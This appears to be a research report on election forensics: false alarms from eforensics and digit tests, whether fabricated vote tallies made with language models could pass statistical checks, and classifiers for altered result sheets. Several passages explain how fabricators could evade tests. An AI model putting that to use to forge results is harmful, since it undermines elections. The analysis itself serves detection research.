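| All eforensics-fraudulent votes, first model | 225,440 |
| Part attributed to deliberate manipulation | 111,088 |
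| All eforensics-fraudulent votes, model with more county adjustments | 210,392 |
| Part attributed to deliberate manipulation | 88,600 |
| Lowest estimate of deliberate manipulation | 25,374 |
| Trump's margin of victory | 120,266 |

The first estimate is 6.4% of Trump's votes, the same share that eforensics estimated for the leader in Ohio in 2004. The lowest estimate, 25,374 votes, could not have changed the result. Even if all of them had been stolen from Kamala Harris, returning them would have narrowed the margin by only about 51,000.

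Mebane wrote seven pages into the paper that "maybe most or almost all of the incremental manufactured votes are false positives", because both parties had campaigned so intensively in the state. The Alliance nevertheless announced that an expert had confirmed its concerns. Walker and Huseman (2026) consulted ten specialists for *His model was built to detect voter fraud*, and all ten doubted that eforensics can accurately detect fraud in American elections. One of them, Marc Meredith, noted that registered Republicans had turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every Pennsylvania county. So partisan enthusiasm would produce the combination of high turnout and high Trump support that the model treats as fraud.

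Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Meredith also ran the model on simulated data without fraud, and it found about as much fraud as in Pennsylvania. Kim (2026), in *Fraud Detection Without Specificity*, found similar false alarms in data designed to resemble Korean elections. Mebane said the first result was "no surprise", since an election simulated without fraud could still contain strong mobilisation or strategic voting. He prefers to test the model on real elections, and points to cases in France and Mexico where it found anomalies and courts or election authorities annulled results or identified serious problems. Those cases can show that the model flags elections with real problems, but not that it avoids flagging sound ones.

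Mebane used data from the Alliance without checking them with election officials. After Walker and Huseman pointed out errors in how he interpreted the data, he revised his findings on extreme fraud. His original paper singled out Philadelphia and Huntingdon counties, and the revised version named Philadelphia and Bradford without explaining the change.

Pennsylvania had already carried out risk-limiting audits and smaller spot checks of the 2024 vote, under a chief election official appointed by the losing party. Reason wrote in September 2025 that no credible audit or court had supported the Alliance's claims. Audit quality varied between states. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group, objected that Michigan certifies results from computer totals and audits the paper ballots months after the election. This is a good argument for earlier audits, but it does not strengthen the turnout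 plots as evidence of fraud.

In November 2025 the Alliance sued Pennsylvania's chief election official and three counties to obtain a hand count. A judge dismissed the case but allowed the group to refile, and in August 2026 it submitted a new complaint that did not mention Mebane.

### How the false alarms arose

In a YouTube video with more than a million views, Shiva Ayyadurai compared Michigan voters who ticked a single box for all the candidates of the party they preferred with those who chose a candidate for each office separately. He expected the gap between Trump's shares in the two groups to be the same in every precinct, a null model that can look like common sense but is wrong. He found instead that the higher Trump's share was in the first group, the further it fell behind in the second, and concluded that machines had switched votes to Biden.

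But both shares imperfectly measure Trump's local popularity, so where one is unusually high, the other is usually less extreme. This pattern is called regression to the mean. Eggers and colleagues found the same relationship in 32 of 35 Alabama counties in 2008, when nobody suspected fraud.

An analyst who runs enough tests will also find an apparent anomaly. When Groharing and McCune tested each first digit separately, at least one digit departed significantly from Benford's law in 200 of their 448 sets of results (45%). If the nine tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such departure in about 37% of sets.

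One popular claim, from an anonymous analysis, was that Biden had received 5.6% more votes than he should have in counties using certain voting machines, including those made by Dominion. Eggers and colleagues attributed this claim partly to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. With adjustments for the 2016 result and for differences between states, Biden did very slightly worse in counties with Dominion machines. In a separate study, the economist John Lott claimed to find irregularities in absentee votes, but his conclusion reversed when Eggers and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which he had compared some counties.

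Data errors have misled experienced analysts as well as amateurs. In Honduras in 2017, the OAS reported that the opposition's lead had collapsed in the same way in every department. Idrobo and colleagues found that the graphs for all 18 departments apparently reproduced the national trend, with only the time stamps changed. In South Korea in 2020, Mebane analysed data from an anonymous source that appeared to omit about 100,000 votes and an entire constituency. Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026) reports that politicians used his estimates to allege fraud, although the Supreme Court found no evidence of misconduct. Mebane later took his paper down because of errors.

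Even with correct data, an analyst who does not know the local rules can mistake an ordinary pattern for fraud. In 2020, postal ballots leaned towards Biden, and the order of counting explained reversals in two states. North Carolina processed postal ballots in advance, so Biden led early in the evening but lost the state. Pennsylvania could not start processing them until election day, so Trump led there for more than two days before Biden overtook him.

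### Who should use the tests

In *Beyond the Ballot*, a survey for the Heritage Foundation, Dayaratna (2024) argues that the public should be able to run these tests. He wants states to publish machine-readable results for each polling station or precinct, including the number of registered voters, so that people can report compelling evidence to the authorities. His best example is a 2018 congressional election in North Carolina. The political scientist Michael Herron compared absentee votes with election-day votes and found that Bladen County differed sharply from other counties and earlier elections. The state election board considered his analysis alongside detailed evidence of fraud by Republican operatives and ordered a new election.

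In his survey, Dayaratna also takes the model's output at face value, citing eforensics' findings of incremental fraud in Germany and Canada as an example of the method at work. Given how the model performs on data without fraud, these findings are at least as likely to be false positives as real fraud.

Public alarms also do harm when they are wrong. In *Does Exposure to Election Fraud Research Undermine Confidence in Elections?* (2024), Inbok Rhee and other political scientists showed some South Korean voters hypothetical fraud claims by foreign academics. According to an article in The Conversation, 1,750 adults took part. The claims reduced confidence in the results, especially among supporters of the losing party. South Korea returned to hand counting in 2024, partly to address the doubts that followed the 2020 election.

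Kirill Kalinin, a former student of Mebane's who has worked with him on election forensics, therefore wants analysts to rule out other explanations before alleging fraud. He told Walker and Huseman that methods such as eforensics work "well on autocracies" but that he was less sure about democracies. In Daily Press' *Disputed data, familiar claims* (2026), Taylor said that his group's statistics were "not proof of anything" and that only the paper trail could settle the matter. His critics agree with him on this. But his group has written to officials in at least six states, and a test that flags ordinary American elections gives those officials little reason to hand-count ballots in one place rather than another.

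MITRE's *Data Analytics to Enhance Election Transparency* (2021) reported no evidence of fraud, manipulation or uncorrected error in eight states in 2020. If a test has little power to detect fraud, however, finding none is only weak evidence that none took place.

Restricting the data to officials would be worse, because outsiders could no longer add up the station results or check an official analysis. It would be better to let an alarm justify examining particular ballots or result sheets, but not making a public accusation. Idrobo and colleagues recommend that election observers decide in advance when to use statistics, have others review the work, and publish their data and code with their report. The OAS released its code months after Morales had left office, too late for Rosnick's correction to affect the decisions that the OAS audit had influenced.

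## Whether fabricated numbers can pass the tests

A test can also fail by passing fabricated results. Generative models may make this more common by helping falsifiers avoid the mistakes that many tests detect. How much the models help depends on what an analyst can compare the numbers with.

### The indistinguishability argument

If honest and fabricated results follow the same distribution, a test's power equals its false positive rate, whichever features the test examines. A test with a 5% false positive rate then flags 5% of fabricated elections, which is no better than choosing elections to investigate at random.

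More generally:

power − false positive rate ≤ D

D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the honest and fabricated distributions assign to any set of results. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no possible results. In the worked example of the last-digit test, officials invented every tally in a region and favoured low digits. The distance for a single last digit was 0.07, so a test of one count at the 5% level could detect the fabrication at most 12% of the time. Over 1,000 stations the small differences accumulated, and the power reached 98%. If the invented digits had exactly the same distribution as honest ones, testing more stations would not help.

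Mebane applied this reasoning to digit tests in 2013. The tests rely on falsifiers being careless or unsophisticated, or unable to control precisely what numbers their methods produce. But well-known algorithms can give invented numbers any distribution, including the one used as the benchmark in a second-digit test. In a footnote, Beber and Scacco limit their claim to numbers that officials fabricated "without the aid of a count-generating algorithm". They also found evenly spread last digits in counts from a 2006 simulation that Mebane had designed to fit the second-digit law. Ordinary software could therefore generate counts that passed both digit tests long before language models existed.

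Fabricated numbers can fit a test's null model better than genuine ones, because the model only approximates an honest election. In simulations by Deckert and colleagues, the second-digit test flagged 34% of honest elections. The same test would flag numbers drawn from Benford's law itself only 1% of the time. An analyst who knew how honest elections depart from Benford's law could treat a very close fit as suspicious, but nobody has a reliable description of those departures.

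### What else the numbers have to match

The argument applies only to the features that a test examines. A set of tallies may pass every digit test and still conflict with other records of the same election.

| Record | What a fabricated result has to do | Influence of an insider over the record |
|---|---|---|
| Voter register | Stay within the number of registered voters | Usually strong |
| Accreditation total | Stay within the number of accredited voters | Strong, unless others keep their own record |
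| Other contests at the station | Show a similar number of ballots | Strong if the same officials run them |
| Past results | Show a believable change | Can consult but not alter them |
| Neighbouring stations | Fit the local pattern | Can alter it only by falsifying more stations |
| Exit polls and independent counts | Agree within sampling error | Usually none |
| Party agents' copies | Agree exactly | None, if the agents are independent |
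| Ballots | Agree in a recount | Only by tampering with the ballots |

Results from neighbouring polling stations can reveal an inconsistency, as in the Russian town of Vlasikha, which is less than three kilometres across. In one of its districts, voters at three stations chose among the same 11 candidates. Podlazov and Makarov report that four Communists and one United Russia candidate led at station 215, where they found no tampering. One Liberal Democrat and four United Russia candidates led at stations 216 and 217, where somebody had apparently replaced the ballots. Soldiers and civilians may vote differently even in a town this small, so the contrast alone would not have proved fraud, but it would have been a good reason to look at the ballots.

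*Novelty Detection for Election Fraud* (2022) uses a similar comparison for a machine-learning detector. It assumes that nearby areas with similar populations should vote alike and that polls help predict local results. Such a detector is harder to fool than a digit test, but a falsifier can consult the same polls, census figures and earlier results as the analyst. With a generative model or ordinary statistical software, the falsifier could use them to keep each invented result close to what the analyst would predict.

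The predictions are also too imprecise to reliably reveal a small fraud. Suppose polls and past results predict candidate A's national share with a standard error of two percentage points. A test at the 5% significance level would detect a fraud that added six points about 85% of the time. It would detect a fraud that added two points, enough to change the winner of a close election, only 17% of the time.

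*In Search of the Black Swan* (2012), an analysis of Venezuela's disputed recall referendum, argues that fraud can in principle escape standard statistical methods, and can also escape an audit if the auditors don't choose stations at random. It therefore uses two outside measures of opinion, exit polls and the signatures people had given before the vote. Both should be related to the result, though neither predicts it exactly. A falsifier could have taken the signatures into account, since they were known in advance. Exit polls are harder to anticipate because interviewers collect the answers on the day of the vote.

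Party agents' copies are a much stricter test, because the official result must match them exactly instead of only being plausible. If the agent at the hypothetical polling station has a sheet with 228 votes for A and 174 for B, an official result of 231 to 171 is as clearly false as one of 288 to 114. Callen and Long report in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* that photographing result sheets, in an experiment covering 471 polling centres in Afghanistan in 2010, reduced votes by 25% for the candidate most likely to be buying them from officials.

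### Why earlier frauds left traces

Analysts have found signs of fraud even though digit tests are easy to avoid, partly because most fraud has been carried out locally. Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud*, describe it as the work of many political operatives whose interests differ from those of the leader they serve. The leader cannot easily see how much each one does. The operatives expect a reward only if the leader wins, so they are more willing to cheat when victory looks likely. As a result, they behave like a herd and usually deliver either too much fraud or too little.

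The theory explains why popular leaders often preside over fraud they did not need. It also predicts that fraud increases with a leader's genuine support, and Rundlett and Svolik found preliminary evidence of this in the Russian elections of 2011 and 2012. This excess fraud helps analysts because stations where eager officials report almost 100% turnout stand out on a plot.

Some falsifiers may also want their superiors to notice the falsification. From 2004 to 2012 the Russian president appointed regional governors, and Sidorkin and Vorobyev describe the ruling side's election results as crucial to a governor's chances of reappointment. Mebane and Kirill Kalinin have argued that turnout figures divisible by five signal loyalty to the Kremlin, and they linked these figures to changes in the regions' funding from the central government.

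Mebane tested part of this idea on the station results. For each multiple of five, he compared vote counts at stations whose percentages rounded to it with counts at stations up to 2.5 points away. He then shuffled the counts among these stations 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce so large a difference. In 2012, Putin had significantly more votes at stations where his share was about 70, 75, 80 or 85% than at stations with nearby percentages. Three of his four opponents also had more votes there. Ballot stuffing for Putin would have raised only his count, so Mebane suspected that officials had chosen the percentages first and then made up counts to fit.

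Mack (2016), in *The Fingerprints of Fraud*, distinguishes between fraud meant to win and fraud meant to display power. Falsifiers who only want to win can be expected to hide their fraud, while those displaying power often leave obvious traces. Much of the evidence for turnout tests comes from Russia, where falsifiers may have had reasons not to hide. The tests' success there is therefore weak evidence that they would work in a close election where falsifiers need the public to believe the result.

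### Whether falsifiers have adapted to the tests

After Russia's 2016 parliamentary election, Kalinin and Mebane suggested that officials had been reading the research and might be giving researchers "the statistical finger". In their article, reproduced in Almendron's *When the Russians fake their election results*, most of the standard indicators pointed to anomalies, but two were suspiciously perfect. The mean second digit of the number of voters in 96,869 precincts was 4.187, exactly the value expected under Benford's law, and the mean last digit of United Russia's votes was 4.5, the value expected if all last digits are equally likely.

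The digits are weak evidence for this. Even if the true second-digit mean was 4.187, the observed mean would match it to three decimal places only about 4% of the time. But this was one of many figures in a table covering turnout and several parties, so a coincidence somewhere in the table is not surprising. A last-digit mean of 4.5 is normal for a large set of real counts, and adding votes to real counts usually leaves it unchanged. Kalinin and Mebane also found similarly perfect digits in elections from 2004 onward. Beber and Scacco didn't publish their last-digit test until 2012, so Russian officials can hardly have been responding to it in 2004.

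The same election had far too many round percentages, and an exit poll by a polling agency close to the state put United Russia at 44.5%, against an official result of about 55%. Kalinin and Mebane concluded that officials could not pass every test, because domestic politics gave them a reason to keep sending signals. Later evidence supports this part of their argument. Meduza (2024) reported that the link between turnout and the ruling side's share and the spikes at round percentages both reached unprecedented levels in the 2024 presidential election. Russian analysts had by then been publishing both patterns for more than a decade, so many officials evidently either did not know about the tests or had no reason to care.

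Vlasikha provides better evidence of disguise. Podlazov and Makarov needed several tests because the false ballots left different traces in different places. At station 216, where officials had mixed the ballots before counting them, the longest run of identical votes had a probability of about 1 in 4,000 in an honest count, which did not meet the researchers' threshold of one in a billion. But the number of switches between votes and non-votes for a candidate had a probability of about 1 in 10²¹. Mixing had broken up the long runs but still left far fewer switches than independent ballots would produce.

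Only the revised test caught the fraud at station 217, so combining tests revealed disguised fraud that a single test would have missed. It also gave the researchers more chances of a false alarm. The falsifiers also had to handle paper ballots, and their tampering left traces in photographs and in the order of the count. An official who invents a tally on a computer leaves no traces of this kind.

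### Central fabrication

A single office that produced all the tallies with software could avoid many of these traces. The numbers would not show the habits of individual officials, and the office could limit the fraud to what it needed instead of aiming for round percentages. It could also make the results consistent with the voter register and with earlier elections. A generative model would mainly reduce the office's need for expert labour, since a competent statistician could have done the same work twenty years ago.

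Fabricating results in an office is difficult because the ballots are counted at the stations. If the office replaces the results afterwards, the new tallies contradict the signed sheets and the party agents' copies. If it sends out numbers beforehand, thousands of presiding officers have to write them down instead of the real count, often in front of party agents, and any officer could leak the instructions. This kind of fraud is easiest where parties have no agents and the election body does not publish station results, but analysts have little to test in those places.

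Central fabrication would also conflict with the incentives that produced the Russian traces, because a governor whose career depends on delivering votes may want to exceed a modest target from the capital. Mack adds the statistical objection that coordinating fraud across many stations makes it systematic, so it should leave a pattern. That is probably true of people following a common instruction, such as a target percentage, but software can vary the numbers from station to station, so coordination need not leave an obvious one.

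Local officials might instead each ask a chatbot for plausible results. People who make up numbers favour different digits, and these biases partly cancel out when an analyst pools many result sheets. Officials who used the same chatbot might all get numbers with the same bias, which pooling would then make easier to detect.

### How language models choose numbers

Most experiments on this bias ask a model for a random whole number within a range. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that models favour certain numbers even at a high temperature, a setting that makes output more variable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. The model answered 42 in 78% of them and, when told not to pick 42, answered 37 in 52% of calls.

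Instead of sampling, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that a model gives to every number in the range. He tested 18 families of open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public. In 15 of them, he could compare the original text predictor with a version trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. The instruction-trained version spread its probability less evenly across the numbers in every case. In the most extreme case, one of Google's small Gemma models gave 17 a probability of almost 100% when Ansari asked it for a number from 1 to 30 and started the answer for it.

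The instruction-trained models also almost never chose multiples of ten, which appeared at most 12% as often as they would in a uniform random draw. In this they resembled the volunteers who avoided zero in experiments more than the Nigerian officials who wrote too many zeros. The original predictors chose multiples of ten about as often as expected. The most frequent choice varied among models. For ranges above ten, no number was the top choice in more than 42% of the cases Ansari examined.

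An official who fabricates a result sheet needs a series of numbers. West and Potts, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), found that models' numbers are closer to uniformly distributed when written as a sequence than when generated one at a time, because the model's input includes the numbers it has already written. However, chatbots repeated numbers less often than chance would, as people do. Zhao, Du and Wang, in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2, a harder task, asking each for 1,000 draws from each of 15 named distributions. When a model wrote all the draws in one answer, the median pass rate was 7%, and the best model passed 40%. When the researchers requested each draw separately, ten of the models passed none.

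Training text may bias the numbers that language models make up. According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), low digits are more common in one large training collection, as Benford's law predicts, and models tend to produce low digits when they get a number wrong. In fabricated vote counts, this tendency would be a flaw if it affected the last digits, which should be evenly spread.

A habit as strong as avoiding zero would be easy to detect. If a chatbot wrote tallies that never ended in 0 but used the other nine digits equally often, the last-digit test would need about 130 stations for a power of 98%, compared with 1,000 in the earlier example with human habits. But none of these experiments had a model produce vote counts. A model that avoids 30 as a "random" number may not avoid 230 as a number of votes, particularly if the request includes real results to imitate.

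The bias also matters only when the model itself picks the numbers. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual remedy, having the model write a short program that calls a random number library. The numbers then come from the library and don't carry the model's bias. For this, the model only needs to be good at describing the distribution, and Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o is. Across five tasks, its descriptions had an average total variation distance of 0.03 from the target, while the average for its individual draws was at least 0.43 under every set of instructions they tried.

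Even the bias in the numbers a chatbot gives directly may not last. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training models to draw from the distributions they state. This bias may expose a careless official who uses a chatbot for a while, but an analyst cannot rely on it.

### Clinical datasets fabricated with GPT-4

The closest controlled experiments come from medicine. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4, which could run Python code, to invent a clinical trial of two kinds of corneal transplant and make one look better than the other, although genuine trials had not found such a difference. GPT-4 produced data on 300 patients.

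The dataset failed closer checks, although it looked convincing at first. AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a copy of a report by *Nature*, describes how the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined it. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, measurements taken before surgery did not correlate with those taken after, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. However, the eye-imaging values passed a check for non-random patterns.

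The epidemiologist Matthias Wjst lists further problems in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* The dataset had no missing values, some operations took place at weekends, and the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. Many patients were exactly 17 years old, which may explain some of the sevens. Wilkinson and Lu had counted the absence of a strong correlation between vision before and after surgery as a warning sign, but Wjst did not expect one. Election analysts similarly disagree about what genuine turnout data should look like.

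In November 2024, a larger team that included Wjst tried to remove the flaws (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*). They had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for three fictional studies, examined them, and used what they found to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, which made 12 more.

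| | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 | 12 |
| Checks applied | 304 | 304 |
| Signs of fabrication | 103 (33.9%) | 14 (4.6%) |

Four of the refined datasets passed as authentic. This result should be compared with how genuine data would perform, since genuine data also fail some checks. If every check had been an independent test at the 5% level, 12 genuine datasets would have failed about 15 of the 304 checks, and only three or four datasets would have passed them all. In that case, the refined datasets would have been no easier to detect than genuine ones. But this assumption probably overstates how often genuine data would fail, which makes the model look better, because some checks were for logical errors, such as a wrongly calculated age, that genuine data should rarely contain.

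The team applied the same kinds of checks before and after writing the instructions. The trial therefore shows that a fabricator who knows the checks can pass most of them. It does not show that the data would pass a check nobody had thought of. Bernd Pulverer, the chief editor of a biology journal, had warned in the *Nature* report that AI could be turned against screening as soon as people knew what it looked for. Most election forensics methods are published, many with code, so a fabricator could learn them.

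Fabricators also benefit from having real data to imitate. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* tested GPT-4o against VitalDB, a database of surgical patients. The model could produce realistic data from a description alone, and its datasets matched the database closely once the researchers supplied summary statistics. Someone fabricating election results often has far more data to work from, because many countries publish past results for every polling station.

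### From clinical data to vote tallies

Most of the mistakes in the unrefined medical datasets have no equivalent in a list of tallies, which contains no first names, birthdays or dates of surgery. The main exception is the missing correlations, because vote counts should correlate with turnout, results at neighbouring stations and previous results. If investigators check only the published numbers, an election is probably easier to fabricate convincingly than a clinical trial.

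Outside records, however, would probably make a false tally easier to catch than the invented trial. Wjst noted that an investigation into the trial would find no registry entry or backup data, but nobody would look for these until they became suspicious. In an election, rival parties watch the count and can take home copies of the result sheets the same night.

The medical trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Models available in late 2026 are much better at writing programs and checking their own work, so they would probably avoid many of the errors in the unrefined datasets without such detailed instructions. It is unknown how often vote tallies fabricated by these models would still be detectable. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which analysts tried to tell polling-station results fabricated by a language model from genuine ones.

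Verena Mack and Lukas Stoetzer describe the nearest experiment, which used people rather than AI, in an article for Democratic Audit. They gave 104 participants genuine results from 90 polling stations in Canada's 2008 election, asked them to alter the results so that a particular party won, and paid them to do it inconspicuously. The last-digit test detected only 21% of the falsified elections, and one of 26 when the party had to win by up to five points. Participants tended to avoid zeros and fives, but many changed only a few stations' results or left the last digits alone.

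This result limits how much AI can help fabricators evade the last-digit test, because people with a small financial incentive already did so about four times out of five. No such baseline exists for tests that compare turnout, neighbouring stations and past results. An experiment with current models would need genuine returns alongside the fabricated ones, to measure false positives as well as power. It would also need to keep the analysts and the fabricators apart, as in *Novelty Detection for Election Fraud*, where the people who simulated the fraud and those who built the detector could not see each other's code.

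## Whether forged result sheets can be recognised from their images

An image of a result sheet can contain evidence that a list of tallies leaves out, such as crossed-out figures, a second colour of ink or the same signature on two forms. Researchers have trained image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures, to find these signs in two large archives of real sheets from Mexico and Kenya. Anyone who falsified those sheets did so by hand. Evidence on detecting documents made or edited with AI comes from controlled tests, mostly on receipts, forms and financial records.

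### Altered sheets in Mexico, 1988

Carlos Salinas of the governing party, the PRI, won Mexico's 1988 presidential election with 50.4% of the vote. On election night the authorities stopped publishing results after about 2% of the sheets, which showed the PRI losing the Mexico City area. President Miguel de la Madrid wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered the interruption. Three days after the election, 300 district councils added up the sheets. A new electoral law let the councils amend any polling station's result and gave the PRI a majority on every council. The government published results only by district and destroyed the ballots in 1992, so the best remaining evidence is the sheets in the National Archive.

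For *The Fingerprints of Fraud: Evidence from Mexico's 1988 Presidential Election* (2019), Cantú photographed and analysed these sheets. There was good reason to suspect them. According to a member of a small opposition party, the parties' certified copy from one station showed 232 votes for the PRI, while the sheet at the district council showed 1,422. At the next station, 184 votes had become 2,488.

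Cantú labelled 1,050 images, half as altered and half as unaltered. He took the altered examples from districts where witnesses had reported tampering, and from others with similar crossed-out or inserted figures. He included some harmless corrections among the unaltered examples so that the program would learn to distinguish them from tampering.

The program is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter gives a high value where the pixels resemble a simple shape such as an edge or a curve. Six layers of filters combine these shapes into larger patterns, and the final layers turn the patterns into a probability that somebody altered the sheet. During training, the program compares this probability with the sheet's label and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Cantú counted a sheet as altered only if the probability was above two-thirds.

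He trained the network on 900 of the labelled images, tested it on the other 150, and repeated this 20 times with different random splits. On average it recognised 85% of the altered sheets and wrongly flagged 7% of the unaltered ones. It flagged at least 30% of the 53,249 sheets in the archive, or about 16,000.

If those error rates hold for the archive, the true share of altered sheets, s, follows from:

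0.85 × s + 0.07 × (1 − s) = 0.30

This gives 29%, because the missed alterations and the false alarms nearly cancel out. The total is therefore more reliable than the individual flags, since about one in six flags would be wrong.

Cantú also ran the network on sheets from Mexico's 2015 legislative election, when nobody had concerns about the count, and it flagged 5% of them. Many of these false alarms came from sheets that were slightly out of position on the election website, so the cropped images included parts of the form that were not in the network's training images.

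Salinas also did better on the flagged sheets from 1988, with a median of 65% of the vote compared with an average of 47% on the others. His main rival, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, had a median of 10% on the flagged sheets and 33% on the others. Random clerical corrections would not favour one candidate. Regional differences might explain some of the gap, since the share of flagged sheets ranged from under 3% in Mexico City to 66% in the state of Tlaxcala, and officials in PRI strongholds may have kept messier records. But together with the parties' copies and the councils' power to change results, the images are strong evidence of widespread tampering.

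The labels are the weakest part of the study. Cantú asked 200 online respondents and four students to pick out altered sheets. Their agreement with his own labels, which he describes as substantial, scored 0.28 and 0.48 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone who matched his labels on about 64% of the altered sheets and 64% of the unaltered ones would score 0.28. The labels evidently depended to some extent on Cantú's own judgement of what counts as an alteration, and the network learned to reproduce that judgement.

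### Irregular sheets in Kenya, 2013

Warner and colleagues applied the same kind of network to about 30,000 Forms 34A from Kenya's 2013 presidential election. Uhuru Kenyatta had won 50.51% of the vote, avoiding a runoff by fewer than 10,000 votes. His opponents went to court with lists of forms that lacked stamps or signatures, and the researchers wanted to know whether such defects indicate fraud.

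Two assistants checked each of 3,000 forms for nine irregularities, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers used 2,000 forms for training, 500 to monitor its progress and 500 for the final test. They started with an existing network trained on a huge public collection of photographs, which reduces the number of labelled forms needed.

| Irregularity | Share of test forms | F1 score |
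|---|---|---|
| QR code missing | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| Poor scan | 0.2% | 1.000 |
| No official stamp | 25.7% | 0.988 |
| Presiding officer did not sign | 0.7% | 0.997 |
| No agents listed | 4.0% | 0.997 |
| At least one agent did not sign | 7.7% | 0.989 |
| No agents signed | 4.9% | 1.000 |
| Agents' signatures appear identical | 5.0% | 0.998 |
| Results edited | 31.6% | 0.928 |

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of flagged forms that really have the irregularity) with recall (the share of irregular forms that the program flags). The scores for the rarest irregularities are weaker evidence than the score for edited results, because they are based on far fewer cases. Only about five test forms lacked a QR code, so a single mistake would lower the F1 score for that category to about 0.9. The reported 0.998 presumably also counts ordinary forms that the program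 correctly passed. The score for edited results is higher than the 0.885 that Warner and colleagues calculated for Cantú's network.

Edited results were about as common in Kenya as in Mexico in 1988, but they were almost unrelated to who won. Turnout was 0.4 percentage points lower at stations with edited sheets, and Kenyatta's share was practically the same. Observers visited 1,727 randomly chosen stations, and the sheets from those stations had as many irregularities as the rest. If the irregularities came from fraud, observers should have deterred some of it.

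Warner and colleagues then looked at 500 edited forms to see what had changed. The median change was zero. Only 26 forms had a change of more than ten, and in almost all of those the officer had written a number on the wrong line and then corrected it. The researchers concluded that tired or poorly trained officials were a more likely cause than systematic fraud.

This is probably right, but the check can miss votes moved from one candidate to another. The entries that Warner and colleagues list are totals, such as registered voters, ballots cast and valid votes. Moving 60 votes from B to A on the invented station's sheet would leave every total unchanged. Their comparison of Kenyatta's share would reveal such transfers only on a large scale. At 60 votes a sheet, moving 10,000 votes would take 167 sheets, which is about half a percent of Kenya's polling stations and too few to affect a national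 average noticeably. Warner and colleagues accept that somebody may have manipulated individual forms.

The finding that procedural problems were more common in opposition strongholds also warrants caution, because it appears only after a statistical adjustment for local conditions. Without the adjustment, such problems were less common in opposition strongholds (24% of forms) than in government strongholds (34%).

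### Honest mistakes

Even a well-run election produces many faulty sheets. Cristian Challú, Enrique Seira and Alberto Simpser studied five national elections in Mexico between 2009 and 2015, each with about 125,000 polling stations. In VoxDev's *The impact of human error in vote tallies* (2021), they report that more than two in five sheets contained an inconsistency. One of their checks is whether party votes and invalid ballots add up to the number of ballots in the box. At the invented station, 228, 174 and 15 should add up to 417. If an honest official forgets to write down the 15 invalid ballots, the sheet fails this check.

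The inconsistencies did not favour any party. Each additional year of schooling among a station's officials reduced their extent by up to 7%, and they were about 17% more common when officials had to carry a digit when adding. Errors also rose in proportion to the number of ballots, so splitting a station in two should give each new sheet about half as many errors without changing the total number of errors. In Kenya, too, stations with about 400 voters had fewer edited sheets than stations with nearly 800.

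Honest mistakes still have political consequences. In Mexico, inconsistent sheets raised the probability of a recount by 22 percentage points, and people in precincts where every sheet had an inconsistency trusted the election authority slightly less. A losing party that wants to discredit a sound election can easily find thousands of real sheets with errors.

### Sheets with no trace of alteration

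Cantú's network can detect changes to a sheet that somebody had already filled in. If an official replaces the whole sheet, there is nothing crossed out for it to detect. Cantú gives an example from the state of Chiapas, where the sheets from 16 consecutive polling stations had the same typography and gave every vote to the PRI. The network may have missed more replaced sheets elsewhere. Among the sheets that it classified as unaltered and that gave Salinas over 90% of the vote, only two in five had an opposition representative's signature. This is one reason Cantú treats his 30% as a minimum.

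Some of the Kenyan classifiers would catch a carelessly forged replacement sheet, because they check for a missing stamp or QR code and for signatures that look alike. An image generator can produce a complete form with a stamp and signatures that differ. It can also change 228 to 288 in a photograph of a real sheet without crossing anything out.

Forged sheets might instead contain too few errors. If 40% of honest sheets contain an inconsistency, and the errors are independent, a batch of 20 honest sheets would have none only about once in 27,000 batches. Checking for this could help investigators who suspect a whole batch, unless the forger has imitated ordinary mistakes. It would not help with a single sheet, because most honest sheets have no inconsistencies either.

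### Detectors of AI-made documents

Other detectors look for faint statistical patterns that image generators leave in the pixels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, tested the case most like a rewritten tally. They used AI editing tools to change one number, date or other short entry in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The changed area typically covered 0.9% of the image.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random forgery a higher suspicion score than a random genuine document. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. TruFor, a general image detector, scored 0.751, compared with 0.96 on an older collection of forgeries. DocTamper, a detector designed for documents, fell from 0.98 to 0.563. GPT-4o, which was simply prompted for a judgement, scored 0.509. Simiao Ren, one of the researchers, is at Scam.ai, which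 sells detection tools and so benefits when existing tools look weak.

Newer image generators have made detection harder. Wu and colleagues rejected OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 because its forgeries were not convincing enough. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 documents forged by its successor, GPT-Image-2. The detectors TruFor and DocTamper scored 0.599 and 0.585, apparently on the same scale. Human participants were right 50.1% of the time. Both detectors still work well on ordinary cut-and-paste forgeries.

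An election official cannot tell from an AUC how many forgeries a detector will find at a tolerable rate of false positives. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Natural Images*, using 545 photographs of real documents and 545 of ordinary scenes. They made AI versions of both in the same way and adjusted each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the real images.

| Detector | AI versions of ordinary scenes found | AI versions of documents found |
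|---|---|---|
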